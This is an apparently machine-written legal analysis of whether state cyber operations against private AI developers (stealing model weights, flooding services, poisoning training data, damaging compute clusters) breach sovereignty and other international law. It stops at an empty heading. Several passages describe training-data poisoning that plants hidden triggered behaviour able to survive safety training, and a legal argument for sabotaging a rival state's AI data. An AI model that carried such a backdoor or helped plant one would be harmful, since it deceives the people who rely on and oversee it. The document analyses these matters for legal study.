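# State cyber and information operations against private AI developers: legality, attribution and proportionality

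## What the operations are and which bodies of law govern them

State cyber and information operations against private AI developers are efforts by governments to copy, corrupt, disrupt or discredit those developers' work. A private AI developer here means a company that trains advanced AI models and that no state owns, such as the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic. The term includes its staff, its systems and the data centres it rents. A cyber operation uses computer networks to gain access to someone else's data or systems, or to copy, alter, disrupt or destroy them. An information operation is an organised effort, often under false identities, to change what people believe about a target. No treaty deals specifically with state operations against AI companies, so lawyers rely on older, more general rules about how states must treat one another.

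### What a developer holds

A state that wants an advanced model without building one will look first at the model weights, the numbers that hold what a trained model has learned. The American research organisation RAND (2024) called weights the crown jewels of an AI company, and training costs explain why. Among models from 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Someone who steals the weights needs only the model's architecture, which the weights themselves may partly reveal, and enough computing power to run the copy. The thief also escapes the monitoring and restrictions the company imposes on its customers.

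Staff knowledge is harder to protect than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines the techniques and design know-how behind AI progress, which are found in code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Some of the most important ideas are short enough to leak in a phone call. Stolen weights give a state one working model, but stolen know-how can improve every model the state trains afterwards, if it has the chips, data and engineers to apply it. A state that lacks those might well prefer the weights.

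Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, is another, slower way to take a model's abilities. A state or a company can do this through ordinary user accounts without breaking in. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, reports that Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it involves roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and the copying model really improves on high-risk tasks such as coding and offensive hacking.

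Other assets matter more to a state that wants to spoil or stop the work. A training run ties up a large cluster of chips for weeks or months, and the time lost to an interruption is hard to recover, even with more money. Training data come largely from public websites and commercial suppliers, so an outsider may be able to corrupt them without entering the company's network. The computers often belong to a cloud provider and may be in another country. They depend on power and cooling, and conventional weapons can reach them. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, noted that Iranian drones had attacked Amazon data centres. A developer also depends on its reputation with customers, regulators and potential recruits, which an information operation can damage without touching any computer the company uses.

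Fear can motivate a state to act against an AI developer as readily as envy can. In a September 2026 article, Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as cybersecurity risks to China's critical infrastructure. Martin (2026) pointed out in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not allege anyone had used either model against China. Chen's article also does not announce an operation against either company. But a government that sees a foreign model as a weapon has a reason to want it stopped, and it would still have that reason if it owned a copy.

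### How exposed developers are

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale for protecting model weights. The newspaper got the rating from two people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Each level represents a class of attacker that a system should be able to stop. RAND defined the classes by people, time and money, and set a number of independent layers of security for each of the upper levels.

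| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Rough upper size of one operation | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million | Two |
| 4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations | 100 specialists, one year, $10 million | Four |
| 5 | The most capable states in the handful of operations they rank highest | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | Eight |

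The gap between levels 3 and 4 matters most here. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each mount a level 4 operation more than 100 times a year, so a company at level 3 is exposed to operations that those states can carry out routinely. RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet reach level 5, which it defines cautiously as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most operations at that level.

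Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the reviews without access to its internal systems, which is a fair complaint about any precise rating. The objection matters less for state attackers, because Anthropic had already conceded in its August 2026 risk report that its protections do not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers who use chains of previously unknown software flaws. It added that no developer of the most advanced models meets the standard for protecting against them. So the dispute is mainly about whether Anthropic has fully reached level 3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, thinks that neither has. She told the newspaper that better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and letting fewer employees near sensitive information (relayed in Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI,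 Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). All of that could slow model development.

Much smaller attackers have broken in too. In 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of a model from its rival Anthropic (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, 2026). Stealing model weights takes more steps than a break-in, so the episode is evidence of general exposure but not enough to determine either company's rating.

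The RAND scale covers only the theft of model weights. RAND deliberately excluded model corruption, and therefore left data poisoning off its list of attacks. It also excluded service disruption, so a company could reach level 4 and still be easy to take offline.

### Four test operations

A hypothetical case makes the legal questions easier to compare. State A acts against a developer headquartered in State B. In the basic version, officers of State A's intelligence service carry out the operation themselves, the two states are at peace, and nobody is hurt. State A can choose from four operations.

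- It copies the weights. Its officers gain access to the developer's systems and send a copy of a model abroad. The developer still has everything it had before, except exclusive possession.
- It floods the public service with traffic. Customers cannot use the model for several days. When the traffic stops, the service recovers, and the loss consists of income and the cost of the response.
- It poisons the training data. The next model comes out faulty, or hides behaviour that its makers did not want. The developer may discover this months later, or never, and may have to repeat an expensive training run.
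- It damages the cluster through its cooling. Chips overheat and fail, and the owner has to replace them.

The four operations differ in their effects, and several of the legal rules depend on those effects. Flooding is immediately visible but temporary. Poisoned data can do lasting harm without leaving a physical trace. Only the attack on the cooling causes physical damage.

### The layers of law

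The UN Charter of 1945 covers the most serious conduct. Article 2(4) bans the threat or use of force between states, and Article 51 preserves a right of self-defence against an armed attack. The International Court of Justice treated armed attacks as the gravest forms of force in its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*. On that reading, a state can violate Article 2(4) without giving the victim a right to respond with force. The United States rejects this distinction and claims a right of self-defence against any unlawful use of force.

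The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential but non-binding study by independent experts of how international law applies to cyber operations, takes the usual approach of comparing an operation's scale and effects with those of a conventional one. Under this approach, damaging the cluster is the clearest candidate for a use of force, since explosives could have caused the same damage. The other three operations are much harder to fit, although France has declined to rule out that an operation without physical effects could qualify.

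The rule of non-intervention forbids a state to coerce another in matters that the other is entitled to decide for itself, such as its economic system or foreign policy. An operation breaches the rule only if it is coercive and concerns such a matter. If State A floods the developer's service with traffic and tells State B that it will stop once State B lifts its export controls on chips, there is a good case that this is unlawful intervention, because it puts pressure on a policy choice. If State A secretly copies the weights because it wants the model, it takes something valuable but does not press State B to decide anything.

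A claimed rule of sovereignty would prohibit a state from carrying out certain acts on another state's territory or networks without consent, even when those acts involve neither force nor coercion. The United Kingdom denies that this separate rule exists, and states that accept it disagree about what violates it. The rule would matter to private developers because a state's sovereign authority covers private as well as public infrastructure on its territory. This position is set out in *Scenario 05* of the International cyber law: interactive toolkit, an online reference work that uses invented cases and is hosted by a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia.

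The law of state responsibility determines when a breach of another rule counts as a state's act, and what the consequences are. It does not itself prohibit specific operations. The main text is the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. A state is responsible when conduct is legally attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The state must then stop the conduct and repair the injury it caused.

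In the toolkit's scenario, attackers flood companies in one state with traffic for days, then use malware to wipe data. The victim state later identifies two of the attackers as military officers in another state's cyber intelligence service. Their government insists that they acted on their own, outside working hours. The toolkit still attributes their conduct to that government because they acted in their official capacity, and a state is responsible for its officials even when they exceed their orders. In the basic version of the running example, then, legal attribution is simple once State B knows who carried out the operation. Identifying them from the evidence is a separate task, called technical attribution.

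The law of armed conflict applies only once an armed conflict exists. It then determines, among other things, whether a developer's data centre is a civilian object or a lawful target. In the basic version of the example, it applies to none of the four operations unless the damage to the cluster is itself enough to start an armed conflict.

Human rights law protects people rather than states. If State A reads the private messages of the developer's engineers to reach the weights, their right to privacy is at issue, and a campaign to intimidate them may also affect their freedom of expression. The developer itself has less protection. The main UN treaty on civil and political rights protects only individuals, while the European system also protects companies' property. States also disagree about how far their duties extend to people abroad. The United States has long held that the UN treaty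 binds it only towards people on its own territory.

The last layer is the domestic law of both states. State A's law determines who may order the operation, and State B's criminal law will almost certainly forbid it. In 2014, for example, American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies and stealing trade secrets. An operation can be a crime in State B even if State A has broken no international obligation to State B.

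### Who may complain

Most of these rules are obligations between states, and companies are not party to them. If State A's officers wreck a privately owned computing cluster in State B, they still injure State B, because the cluster is on its territory. The claim therefore belongs to State B rather than the developer. State B may protest, demand reparation or drop the matter for diplomatic reasons, and international law generally gives the developer no way to compel it to act.

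Rented computing complicates this. Suppose the cluster stands in State C and belongs to a cloud company from State D. State C can complain about what happened on its territory. State B and State D may each be able to take up the claim of its own company, known as diplomatic protection, if State A's act was unlawful and injured that company. The governments of investors usually cannot claim. In the *Barcelona Traction* case of 1970, the International Court of Justice refused to let Belgium claim on behalf of Belgian shareholders in a company incorporated in Canada. Companies can sometimes bring claims themselves, chiefly under investment treaties or in human rights courts that hear companies directly, but a remote operation against a foreign developer will often fall outside both.

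### The lawful responses

An injured state can lawfully respond in several ways. The mildest is retorsion, an unfriendly act that breaks no legal obligation, such as expelling diplomats or imposing most kinds of sanctions. The injured state does not have to prove a legal wrong before using retorsion.

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act, short of force, that one state takes against another to make that state stop or repair its own unlawful act. For example, if an AI developer in State B is flooded with traffic, State B might disrupt the servers sending it. If State B has blamed the wrong state, its response is itself unlawful, even if the mistake was reasonable.

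The plea of necessity excuses a state for breaching an obligation when the breach is its only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The plea is narrow, but unlike countermeasures, it is available even if the other state has done nothing wrong. That makes it attractive to a government that wants to act against a dangerous AI project before any harm occurs.

Self-defence permits force, but only in response to an armed attack. Of the four test operations, only the damage to the cluster comes near that threshold, and one burnt-out data centre with no casualties may well fall short of it. Self-defence must be necessary and proportionate, and countermeasures must also be proportionate. Only states can invoke these four responses, so a developer that broke into State A's servers on its own initiative to delete the stolen weights could not rely on any of them.

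## Whether breaking into an AI company's systems violates sovereignty

The bans on force and coercive intervention do not cover most break-ins at a developer, so whether State A has broken international law depends mostly on the sovereignty rule. The answer also determines whether State B may respond with countermeasures.

Most governments that have published a legal position accept sovereignty as a rule that cyber operations can violate, though the United States has avoided committing itself. Some of the governments that accept the rule treat unauthorised access itself as a violation, while others require some harmful effect.

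### Access as the violation

The African Union has stated the stricter view most plainly. Its Common Position, issued on behalf of its 55 member states in January 2024, declares unlawful "any unauthorized access by a State into the ICT infrastructure" (computers and networks) on another state's territory, and expressly rejects any requirement of a minimum level of harm. *Common position of the African Union (2024)* (2024), published by CCDCOE, the centre that hosts the interactive toolkit, reproduces the wording.

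The African Union argues that a state has exclusive control over its territory and may therefore keep other states out of computers located there, even if the intrusion would cause no damage. It adds that few states have the skill for sophisticated intrusions, so a rule permitting harmless ones would in practice serve only the powerful. This reasoning draws on the International Court of Justice's 1949 *Corfu Channel* judgment, which found that Britain violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping mines in Albanian waters. The African Union considers the break-in unlawful, but it has reserved its position on countermeasures and so has not yet settled how the victim may respond.

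France reached a similar result in 2019 by different reasoning. According to CCDCOE's *National position of France (2019)*, a foreign state breaches French sovereignty by any cyberattack on French digital systems, or by "any effects produced on French territory by digital means". Kenny (2021) points out in *France, Cyber Operations and Sovereignty* that the French definition of a cyberattack includes acts meant to damage the confidentiality of data, which covers copying model weights. The clause on effects is not limited to government systems, even if "French digital systems" conceivably is.

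Opinio Juris' *France's Declaration on International Law in Cyberspace* (2019) identified a practical advantage of this approach. Computer emergency teams, the Convention on Cybercrime and national criminal laws already classify incidents by whether someone penetrated a system. A developer's investigators can often establish that an intruder got in long before they know what the intruder did there.

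Austria's paper of April 2024, reproduced in CCDCOE's *National position of Austria (2024)* (2024), bears most directly on companies. Its general test resembles the one in the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, but Austria added that espionage, "including industrial cyber espionage against corporations", may also violate sovereignty. Austria did not explain when industrial espionage would do so. It did give an example of what it considers a violation against a government victim, in which a foreign state spies on a ministry's network and the ministry, on discovering this, has to shut the whole system down and run a temporary replacement while it cleans up.

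An analysis of the Austrian paper for the legal forum Just Security found this hard to reconcile with an effects test. A corporation performs no governmental function, and copying its files usually damages nothing, so Austria could condemn industrial espionage only by moving towards the access view. According to the analysis, Austria's paper does not explain why spying on a chip manufacturer would breach sovereignty but other unauthorised access would not. An AI developer would be at least as well protected as the chip manufacturer.

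### Effects as the violation

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* experts agreed unanimously that sovereignty is a binding rule, but they set a higher bar for remote operations. In *Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2017), the project's director, Michael Schmitt, and its managing editor, Liis Vihul, explain that earlier violations had typically involved physical acts on another state's territory. The experts reasoned by analogy that a remote operation violates sovereignty if it has physical consequences there.

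They extended this to a loss of functionality that requires physical repair, such as replacing hard drives. They disagreed about whether having to reinstall an operating system was enough, and about operations that alter or delete data while the machines keep working.

Interference with inherently governmental functions is a separate ground for finding a violation, and it requires no damage. The experts meant activities such as holding elections, collecting taxes and conducting key parts of national defence. A state can also violate sovereignty by usurping such a function, for instance if its police investigate on foreign soil without permission.

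A violation is easier to establish when the officers are physically present. If State A's officers enter a data centre in State B and copy the weights onto a drive, nearly all the experts would say they violate State B's sovereignty, although a few would have made an exception for espionage. If the officers copy the weights remotely from State A, most of the experts would look for an effect in State B before finding a violation. This distinction is odd from the developer's perspective, because its loss is the same either way.

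In 2014 hackers destroyed about three-quarters of the computers and servers at the main operations of Sony Pictures, an American film studio. Schmitt and Vihul consider this a violation of American sovereignty if a state was responsible, even though the victim was a private company.

The Manual is not binding, but Canada, Germany and the Netherlands have expressly endorsed its approach to sovereignty, and the Czech Republic, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland follow it to some extent. Germany added that negligible effects do not violate sovereignty.

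The effects view is convenient for intelligence agencies, but there are other reasons to support it. Cyber-capable states constantly enter one another's networks to gather intelligence and maintain access. Kenny argues that under the access view these states would be in permanent violation of one another's sovereignty, and that a rule so widely broken would lose much of its value. An effects test treats an operation as illegal only if it does some identifiable harm in the victim's territory.

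### The four operations under both tests

Under the African Union's wording, a violation depends on access, and two of the operations can succeed without it, so the two tests differ in more than strictness.

| Operation | Access view | Effects view |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | Violation as soon as the officers get in | Probably no violation, because the developer's systems and files still work |
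| Flooding the public service | Doubtful on the African Union's wording; probably a violation on France's | Disputed, because the service recovers without repair |
| Poisoning the training data | Violation if the officers break in to do it; less clear if they corrupt public sources | Hard to classify before the fault appears, and disputed afterwards |
| Damaging the cluster | Violation | Violation, because chips fail and need replacing |

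An operation that damages the cluster is the easiest to classify as a violation of sovereignty. Schmitt and Vihul used nearly the same example, a server park, to argue that it makes no difference whether an attacker physically destroys the machines or permanently compromises them remotely.

Copying a model's weights does not meet the effects test, because the developer can still run, sell and improve the model. State A gains, and State B loses its lead, later, when State A uses the copy. The governmental-functions ground is also a weak basis for finding a violation. Even if State B's defence ministry relies on the model, the theft does not stop the ministry from using it.

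State B could argue that the theft meets the test because of the disruption that follows its discovery, as in Austria's example of the ministry. A developer that finds foreign officers in its network may have to disconnect a training cluster and rebuild it. If that counts as loss of functionality, some thefts of weights would qualify. But legality would then depend on how the victim reacts, so the same theft would violate sovereignty if the developer discovered it and had to rebuild the cluster, but not if nobody ever detected it.

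A traffic flood stops a service from functioning, so the dispute is over how serious or lasting the loss must be. A flood would not meet a standard that requires physical repair, or the looser one that requires reinstalling software, because nothing needs replacing or reinstalling when the traffic stops. A state that accepts that temporary outages can violate sovereignty could count several days without service. Austria has said that a temporary loss of functionality in critical infrastructure may be enough. Under Austria's view, State B would have to show that the developer's service is critical infrastructure or that something critical depended on it.

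The access view does not settle the flood case either, because State A's officers send requests to a service open to the public and need not enter any system. France's reference to "any effects" probably covers the outage, although Just Security's *France's Major Statement on International Law and Cyber* questioned whether France would apply its rule to a brief flood or a mere slowdown.

Data poisoning is the hardest case for the effects test. A model with a hidden flaw can behave normally until it meets a particular trigger, and the flaw can survive standard safety training. State B might argue that such a model was defective from the start and so has lost functionality, but it cannot prove this until someone finds the flaw, perhaps years later. Even then, the developer may need to repeat a training run costing tens of millions of dollars without having to replace any equipment. The experts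 agreed that a few ruined hard drives would be enough to violate sovereignty, but they did not agree on whether damage to data alone would be, however expensive.

Supporters of the access view claim an advantage here, because they can call an intrusion unlawful on the day it happens. This is true if State A's officers break into the developer's data store, but not obviously so if they plant false material on websites they own and wait for the developer to collect it, since they have then accessed nothing without permission. Distillation is similarly difficult to classify, because a state that does it through ordinary accounts may be violating the developer's terms of service, but it is far from clear that the African Union meant to include this when it condemned unauthorised access. France's wording is again wider, though someone would still have to identify an effect on French territory.

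### The vaccine laboratory

CCDCOE's *Scenario 23*, a worked case in the toolkit, resembles two of these operations. It involves a state-run hospital that is both a vaccine research site and the country's main virus-testing centre. During a pandemic, intruders copy eight months of research and clinical trial data, but the hospital keeps full use of the originals. A two-day flood of traffic also prevents the public from finding out about tests or seeing their results. The victim state concludes with high confidence that a neighbouring state was behind both.

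According to the analysis, copying the research probably did not violate sovereignty under the effects test, because the intruders damaged no equipment, did not make the epidemic worse, and left the government as able to manage it as before. The same reasoning applies to copying model weights, if anything more easily, because an AI developer, unlike the hospital, does not belong to the state.

According to the analysis, if the intrusion had compromised the clinical trial so that the researchers had to start again, the delay might have made the theft a violation. The hospital's investigators were only moderately certain that nobody had altered the original data. Similarly, a developer that could not rule out tampering might decide to retrain its model, and State B would then have a concrete loss to point to.

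The analysis reaches the opposite conclusion about the flood, but mostly for reasons that do not apply to an AI company. According to the analysis, people who could not get their results probably infected others, and the outage obstructed the government's handling of a public health crisis. The first reason still requires proof of causation, according to the analysis, since some patients may have gone elsewhere for a test. In an outage, most customers of an AI service would lose time and money. State B would have a better case if its health service or tax authority depended on the model.

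Calling the theft industrial espionage would not help the victim state. The analysis found no customary ban on economic espionage, although the G20 countries declared in 2015 that no country should steal trade secrets to give its companies a competitive advantage. The United States and China made a similar commitment to each other that year. Neither pledge would cover a state that copied model weights solely for its army or intelligence service, with no commercial purpose.

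### Why AI might push states towards the stricter rule

Masahiro Kurosaki, a Japanese professor of international law, thinks AI will make the effects view hard to maintain. In *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, Kurosaki (2026) describes the choice of rule as a trade-off. A strict rule protects a state's networks but also makes the state's own hacking unlawful. States with strong cyber forces have tended to prefer the freedom to operate, while states that are mostly targets have preferred the protection.

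Kurosaki argues that AI changes this calculation in two ways. As governments come to regard model weights and training data as national security assets, they have more to lose from a permissive rule. And the main threats to those assets, theft and poisoning, are the ones an effects test handles worst. He concludes that customary law appears to be moving towards the access view and that AI may speed up this shift. He argues that the United States can no longer put off choosing between its legal position and its policy, but not that it must adopt the access view.

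Kurosaki compares the theft of weights with an earlier theft. In 2015, intruders took the background-investigation records of more than 21 million people from the US government's personnel office, and a former director of the CIA and the NSA still called it "honorable espionage work". Kurosaki thinks this attitude is less tenable for weights, which are a capability rather than information about one. The difference is real for the thief, who acquires a working model. But Kurosaki also writes that the state that loses the weights loses the capability, which is wrong when the thief only makes a copy. State B loses exclusive possession, which may matter a great deal, but it can still use the model.

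Kurosaki's main evidence is that the United States and its allies already behave as if they were entitled to keep other states away from AI assets:

- The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule created the first export control on advanced model weights, with a presumption that licences for most destinations would be refused. The government justified it on national security grounds but rescinded it in May 2025.
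- An executive order of June 2026 directs American agencies to give priority to defending AI systems as critical national infrastructure.
- The Pax Silica declaration, an American initiative launched in December 2025, commits its signatories to protect sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control". It has 24 signatories, including the United Kingdom, Japan and Australia.

Together these are good evidence that governments consider AI assets valuable and under threat, but much weaker evidence that they consider stealing those assets a breach of international law. Export controls restrict what a state's own companies may send abroad and do not address what foreign intelligence services may do. The executive order directs agencies to defend systems, which they would have reason to do whether or not the attacks were lawful, just as governments protect their secrets without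 claiming that every foreign attempt to read them is illegal.

Pax Silica comes closest to a shared view about how other states should behave. But its term "undue" is not a legal term for a violation of sovereignty, and the United Kingdom, a signatory, denies that the sovereignty rule exists. The Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned about advanced AI in June 2026, but Kurosaki notes that they did not mention the legal basis for responding to an attack on it.

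### What counts as evidence of a customary rule

Customary law needs both consistent practice and opinio juris, the belief that the practice is a matter of legal duty or right. Schmitt and Pakkam (2024), in *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum*, treat the national positions that states publish on international law as opinio juris. On that basis, the African Union's statement counts directly towards the access view, whereas an export control does not. Kurosaki accepts that domestic legislation is not itself opinio juris, but argues that the justifications governments give for such measures may come to be read that way as the law develops.

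Declared support for the access view has grown. *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* (2024) argues that the African Union's statement makes it very difficult to maintain that harmless espionage does not violate sovereignty, and Opinio Juris' *The African Union (Rightly) Endorses Pure Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2024) welcomes the statement. Iran has said that intrusion into public or private systems may breach sovereignty, and China has said that no state should engage in cyber espionage against others. But majority support is not enough to form custom, which, as Kurosaki acknowledges, also requires consistent practice and belief among the states whose interests are specially affected. Those surely include both the states that do most of the hacking and its usual victims.

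State practice is the harder problem for a rule against such intrusions, because states constantly spy on one another's networks. Kurosaki replies that a breach does not erase a rule if the state responsible denies the breach. In its *Nicaragua* judgment, the International Court of Justice distinguished between a state that breaks a rule and a state that claims a right to act as it did, and only the claim of right weakens the rule. Neither China nor Russia claimed a right to do what it was accused of. China denied responsibility for the theft of the American personnel records, and Russia denied the SolarWinds intrusion, which American and British authorities attributed to its foreign intelligence service.

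This reply has some merit, but a government may deny spying either because it thinks spying is unlawful or because it wants to protect its methods and avoid a diplomatic row. Canada, New Zealand and the United States have also openly taken the position that international law does not prohibit espionage as such, even when it involves entering a foreign system without consent.

France's own conduct is also a problem for the access view, because France did not deny it. Kenny describes how French gendarmes in 2020 took control of a server in France that belonged to EncroChat, an encrypted phone company. They used it to send a malicious update to more than 60,000 phones in at least 120 states and copied data from the phones. A year earlier, French authorities had altered malware on 850,000 infected computers in 140 states, and they announced the operation less than two weeks before France published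 its strict position on sovereignty. None of the states where the devices were located appears to have consented. These cases support the effects view less than they might seem to, because the Tallinn experts would probably have objected to such police operations as a usurpation of governmental functions. But they suggest that France has not treated its own rule as a limit on what it does abroad.

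Much of the disagreement is about which side has to prove its case. Schmitt and Vihul argue that spies who operate physically on foreign territory need a customary exception to an established rule, and that they do not have one, because states spy without claiming that it is right. They quote the American lawyer Quincy Wright, who wrote in 1962 that "a sense of wrong" accompanies the practice. If the rule already covers remote access, the same argument applies to a hacker who copies weights from abroad. If it does not, the African Union and France need to show that states have extended it, and constant remote spying makes that hard to show. But Schmitt and Vihul accept that a state may have a reasonable case that it has not infringed another's territorial integrity if its remote operation causes neither damage nor loss of functionality.

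On present evidence, it is unclear whether the remote theft of weights is unlawful. Kenny favours a low threshold that excludes trivial intrusions but does not require physical damage. Kurosaki's policy evidence is more useful here than in the argument about opinio juris. If a government has restricted the export of model weights on national security grounds, an accused state will find it harder to dismiss their theft as trivial. The rescinded American rule supports that argument less strongly than a rule still in force would, but it still records an official judgement about the harm.

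### Where states could settle the question

More governments are now publishing their views on how international law applies in cyberspace. EU Cyber Direct's *European Approaches to the Application of International Law in Cyberspace* found that 13 of the European Union's 27 members had done so by April 2024. The legal technology company HaystackID counts 35 states worldwide, along with common positions from the African Union and the European Union. Many states have therefore not published their own view, and many of the published positions contain little about espionage.

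The Tallinn experts' answer may change too. In 2021 CCDCOE began sponsoring a revision, the Tallinn Manual 3.0, which was planned to take five years. It invited outside experts to suggest changes based on what states have said and done since the last edition. The Belfer Center's *Securing Tomorrow* (2026), an account of CCDCOE's annual conference in May 2026, describes the Manual's influence but does not mention a new edition.

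Governments can now also argue about the rule in the UN's Global Mechanism, which UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes as a permanent, state-led forum. It held its first substantive meeting in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. According to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, the agenda for the third day included international law, a dialogue with outside organisations and the start of talks on confidence-building. Kurosaki reports that the United States had opposed a separate group on international law within the forum.

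The forum gives states a chance to provide the direct evidence of opinio juris that the export controls and declarations lack. The United States would provide it by telling other governments there that copying model weights from an American company violates American sovereignty. Other states could then cite that statement as a precedent the next time they found American intelligence officers in their own companies' networks.

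## The case that espionage and non-destructive sabotage are lawful

Those who consider espionage and non-destructive sabotage lawful argue that a state may use its cyber capabilities unless a specific rule forbids it, and that no rule generally forbids intrusions that destroy nothing and coerce nobody. They therefore do not have to prove that states have a right to spy or sabotage. Neither the United States nor Britain has told other governments that copying model weights violates sovereignty, and doing so would cast doubt on much of their own hacking.

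### The British and American positions

Jeremy Wright, then Attorney General, gave the first ministerial account of the British view in *Cyber and International Law in the 21st Century* (2018). He accepted that sovereignty is fundamental to the international system but was "not persuaded" that it creates a specific rule for cyber activity beyond the ban on intervention. The UK government's *Application of international law to states' conduct in cyberspace* (2021) argued that a prohibition must be clearly established in custom or in a treaty that binds the states concerned, and that a general concept like sovereignty is not clear enough to establish one. Braverman, a later Attorney General, repeated the position in *International Law in Future Frontiers* (2022) and added that states should preserve room for the legitimate activity that crosses borders "millions of times a second".

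Britain also has operational reasons to reject a sovereignty rule. In the same 2018 speech, Wright confirmed that Britain was building an offensive cyber capability. He also said that Britain need not always warn a state before taking countermeasures against a covert intrusion, because a warning could expose sensitive methods. Kurosaki links this position to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, whose non-destructive intrusions into foreign networks could be challenged under a sovereignty rule. In Wright's view, those intrusions need no legal excuse unless they amount to intervention.

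Paul Ney, the Pentagon's general counsel, reached a similar conclusion from state practice. In *Some Considerations for Conducting Legal Reviews of U.S. Military Cyber Operations* (2020), he found too little consistent practice based on a sense of legal duty to conclude that customary law generally prohibits cyber operations on another state's territory that amount to neither force nor intervention. He pointed out that many states had not publicly commented on countless known intrusions into foreign networks. He also compared cyber operations with traditional espionage, which most states punish under their own law but no treaty bans.

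Ney tied this view to the American strategy of "defend forward", under which US forces disrupt hostile cyber activity at its source. He said the Pentagon often cannot establish in time whether hostile activity is unlawful and which state is responsible, and that countermeasures are unavailable in those cases. Many of these operations would therefore have no obvious legal basis if entering a foreign network were unlawful in itself.

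The formal American position is less definite. The United Nations' *Official compendium of voluntary national contributions* (2021) includes an American statement that remote operations on another state's territory are not unlawful in themselves, most clearly when their effects are trivial or absent. But the United States also accepts that an operation that falls short of a use of force or a prohibited intervention could violate international law "in certain circumstances", which it does not specify. American lawyers could use that wording both to condemn a damaging theft of weights from OpenAI and to approve a quiet theft from a Chinese developer.

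Ney's argument from silence is the weakest part of the case. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice looked for evidence of a new rule in the behaviour of states that act and of states "in a position to react". A government cannot react to an intrusion if it has not noticed it or cannot tell who was behind it. Other governments know who was responsible but keep quiet to protect their sources. Wright himself thought governments had said little partly because the subject was so sensitive, which is different from believing that the intrusions were lawful.

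States' silence is not permission, but Ney used it only to show that they had not agreed on a ban. Ambiguous silence does leave a ban unproved, but the argument was stronger in 2020 than it is now, because the African Union and several individual states have since stated their positions.

### Corn and Jensen on poisoning Chinese data

*"Attacking" Big Data* (2023), by the American lawyers Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, applies similar reasoning to sabotage. It examines whether the United States could lawfully slow China's AI development by corrupting the data that Chinese developers train on. Corn had previously been the senior lawyer at US Cyber Command. In *Concluding Observations on Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2017), he and Robert Taylor, a former Pentagon lawyer, had already rejected as "overly simplistic" the idea that any prejudicial act on another state's territory breaches international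 law.

They chose data because China collects so much of it, which may give its developers an advantage, and because small changes to training data can greatly alter how a system behaves. *Attacking Big Data* (Lieber Institute, 2024), their summary of the chapter, gives the legal argument in three steps.

As with espionage, they find no rule that makes cyber sabotage wrongful as such. They note that states have long practised sabotage outside war, and their examples include the German agents who blew up munitions in New York harbour in 1916, before the United States entered the First World War. Common practice does not make sabotage lawful, and the harbour explosion is an awkward precedent because a claims commission held Germany liable for it in 1939, though under the post-war settlement. Still, the examples do not reveal a general ban, so the legality of an operation has to depend on its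 effects and purpose.

They think data poisoning is unlikely to count as a use of force, so a state that poisons data would not need to justify it as self-defence. The United States could not claim self-defence anyway, because in their view China's AI development is extremely unlikely to count as an imminent armed attack. That development is also not usually a prohibited intervention in American affairs, so the United States could not present the sabotage as a countermeasure, and the operation would have to be lawful in itself.

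The remaining rule is non-intervention, where Corn and Jensen focus on the outcome the saboteur intends. The operation may be coercive if the United States means to dictate China's actions or deprive it of a protected prerogative. They argue that corrupting data is not coercive in itself, and that whether the data are public or private has little bearing on coercion. They would decide case by case, considering factors such as where the data came from and how important the data are at that stage of development.

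They conclude that some sabotage could be unlawful intervention but that international law does not rule out a carefully designed operation, though they add that they are not advocating one. The conclusion depends heavily on the British and American view of sovereignty. A government that treats sovereignty as a rule in its own right could find the same operation unlawful without considering whether it was coercive.

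### Which operations count as force

According to Ney, Pentagon lawyers compare a cyber operation with a conventional attack and look for physical injury or damage. Britain's test is similar. Under either test, State A does not use force by copying the weights, however valuable they are, or by flooding a service that recovers when the traffic stops. Destroying a significant part of the computing cluster probably is a use of force, so the case for giving states latitude does not cover the attack on the cooling.

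Australia's statement in the United Nations compendium describes a wider test. It covers serious or extensive damage to the functioning of objects or critical infrastructure, and includes indirect consequences that a state intends or could reasonably expect. A few days without a chatbot would be very unlikely to qualify, but a long outage might if hospitals or power companies could not operate without the model.

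Whether poisoning is force depends largely on what people will use the model for. Wright said that a state which brings down aircraft by disabling air traffic control systems breaks the law just as it would by bombing the control tower. The same reasoning should apply if State A uses training data to plant a flaw in a model that it knows will help control aircraft, and people die. Corn and Jensen's "unlikely" is a fair judgement about poisoning that makes a model worse at writing code or translating documents, but it is much less reliable for a model that will run machinery.

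### How an operation against a company can coerce a state

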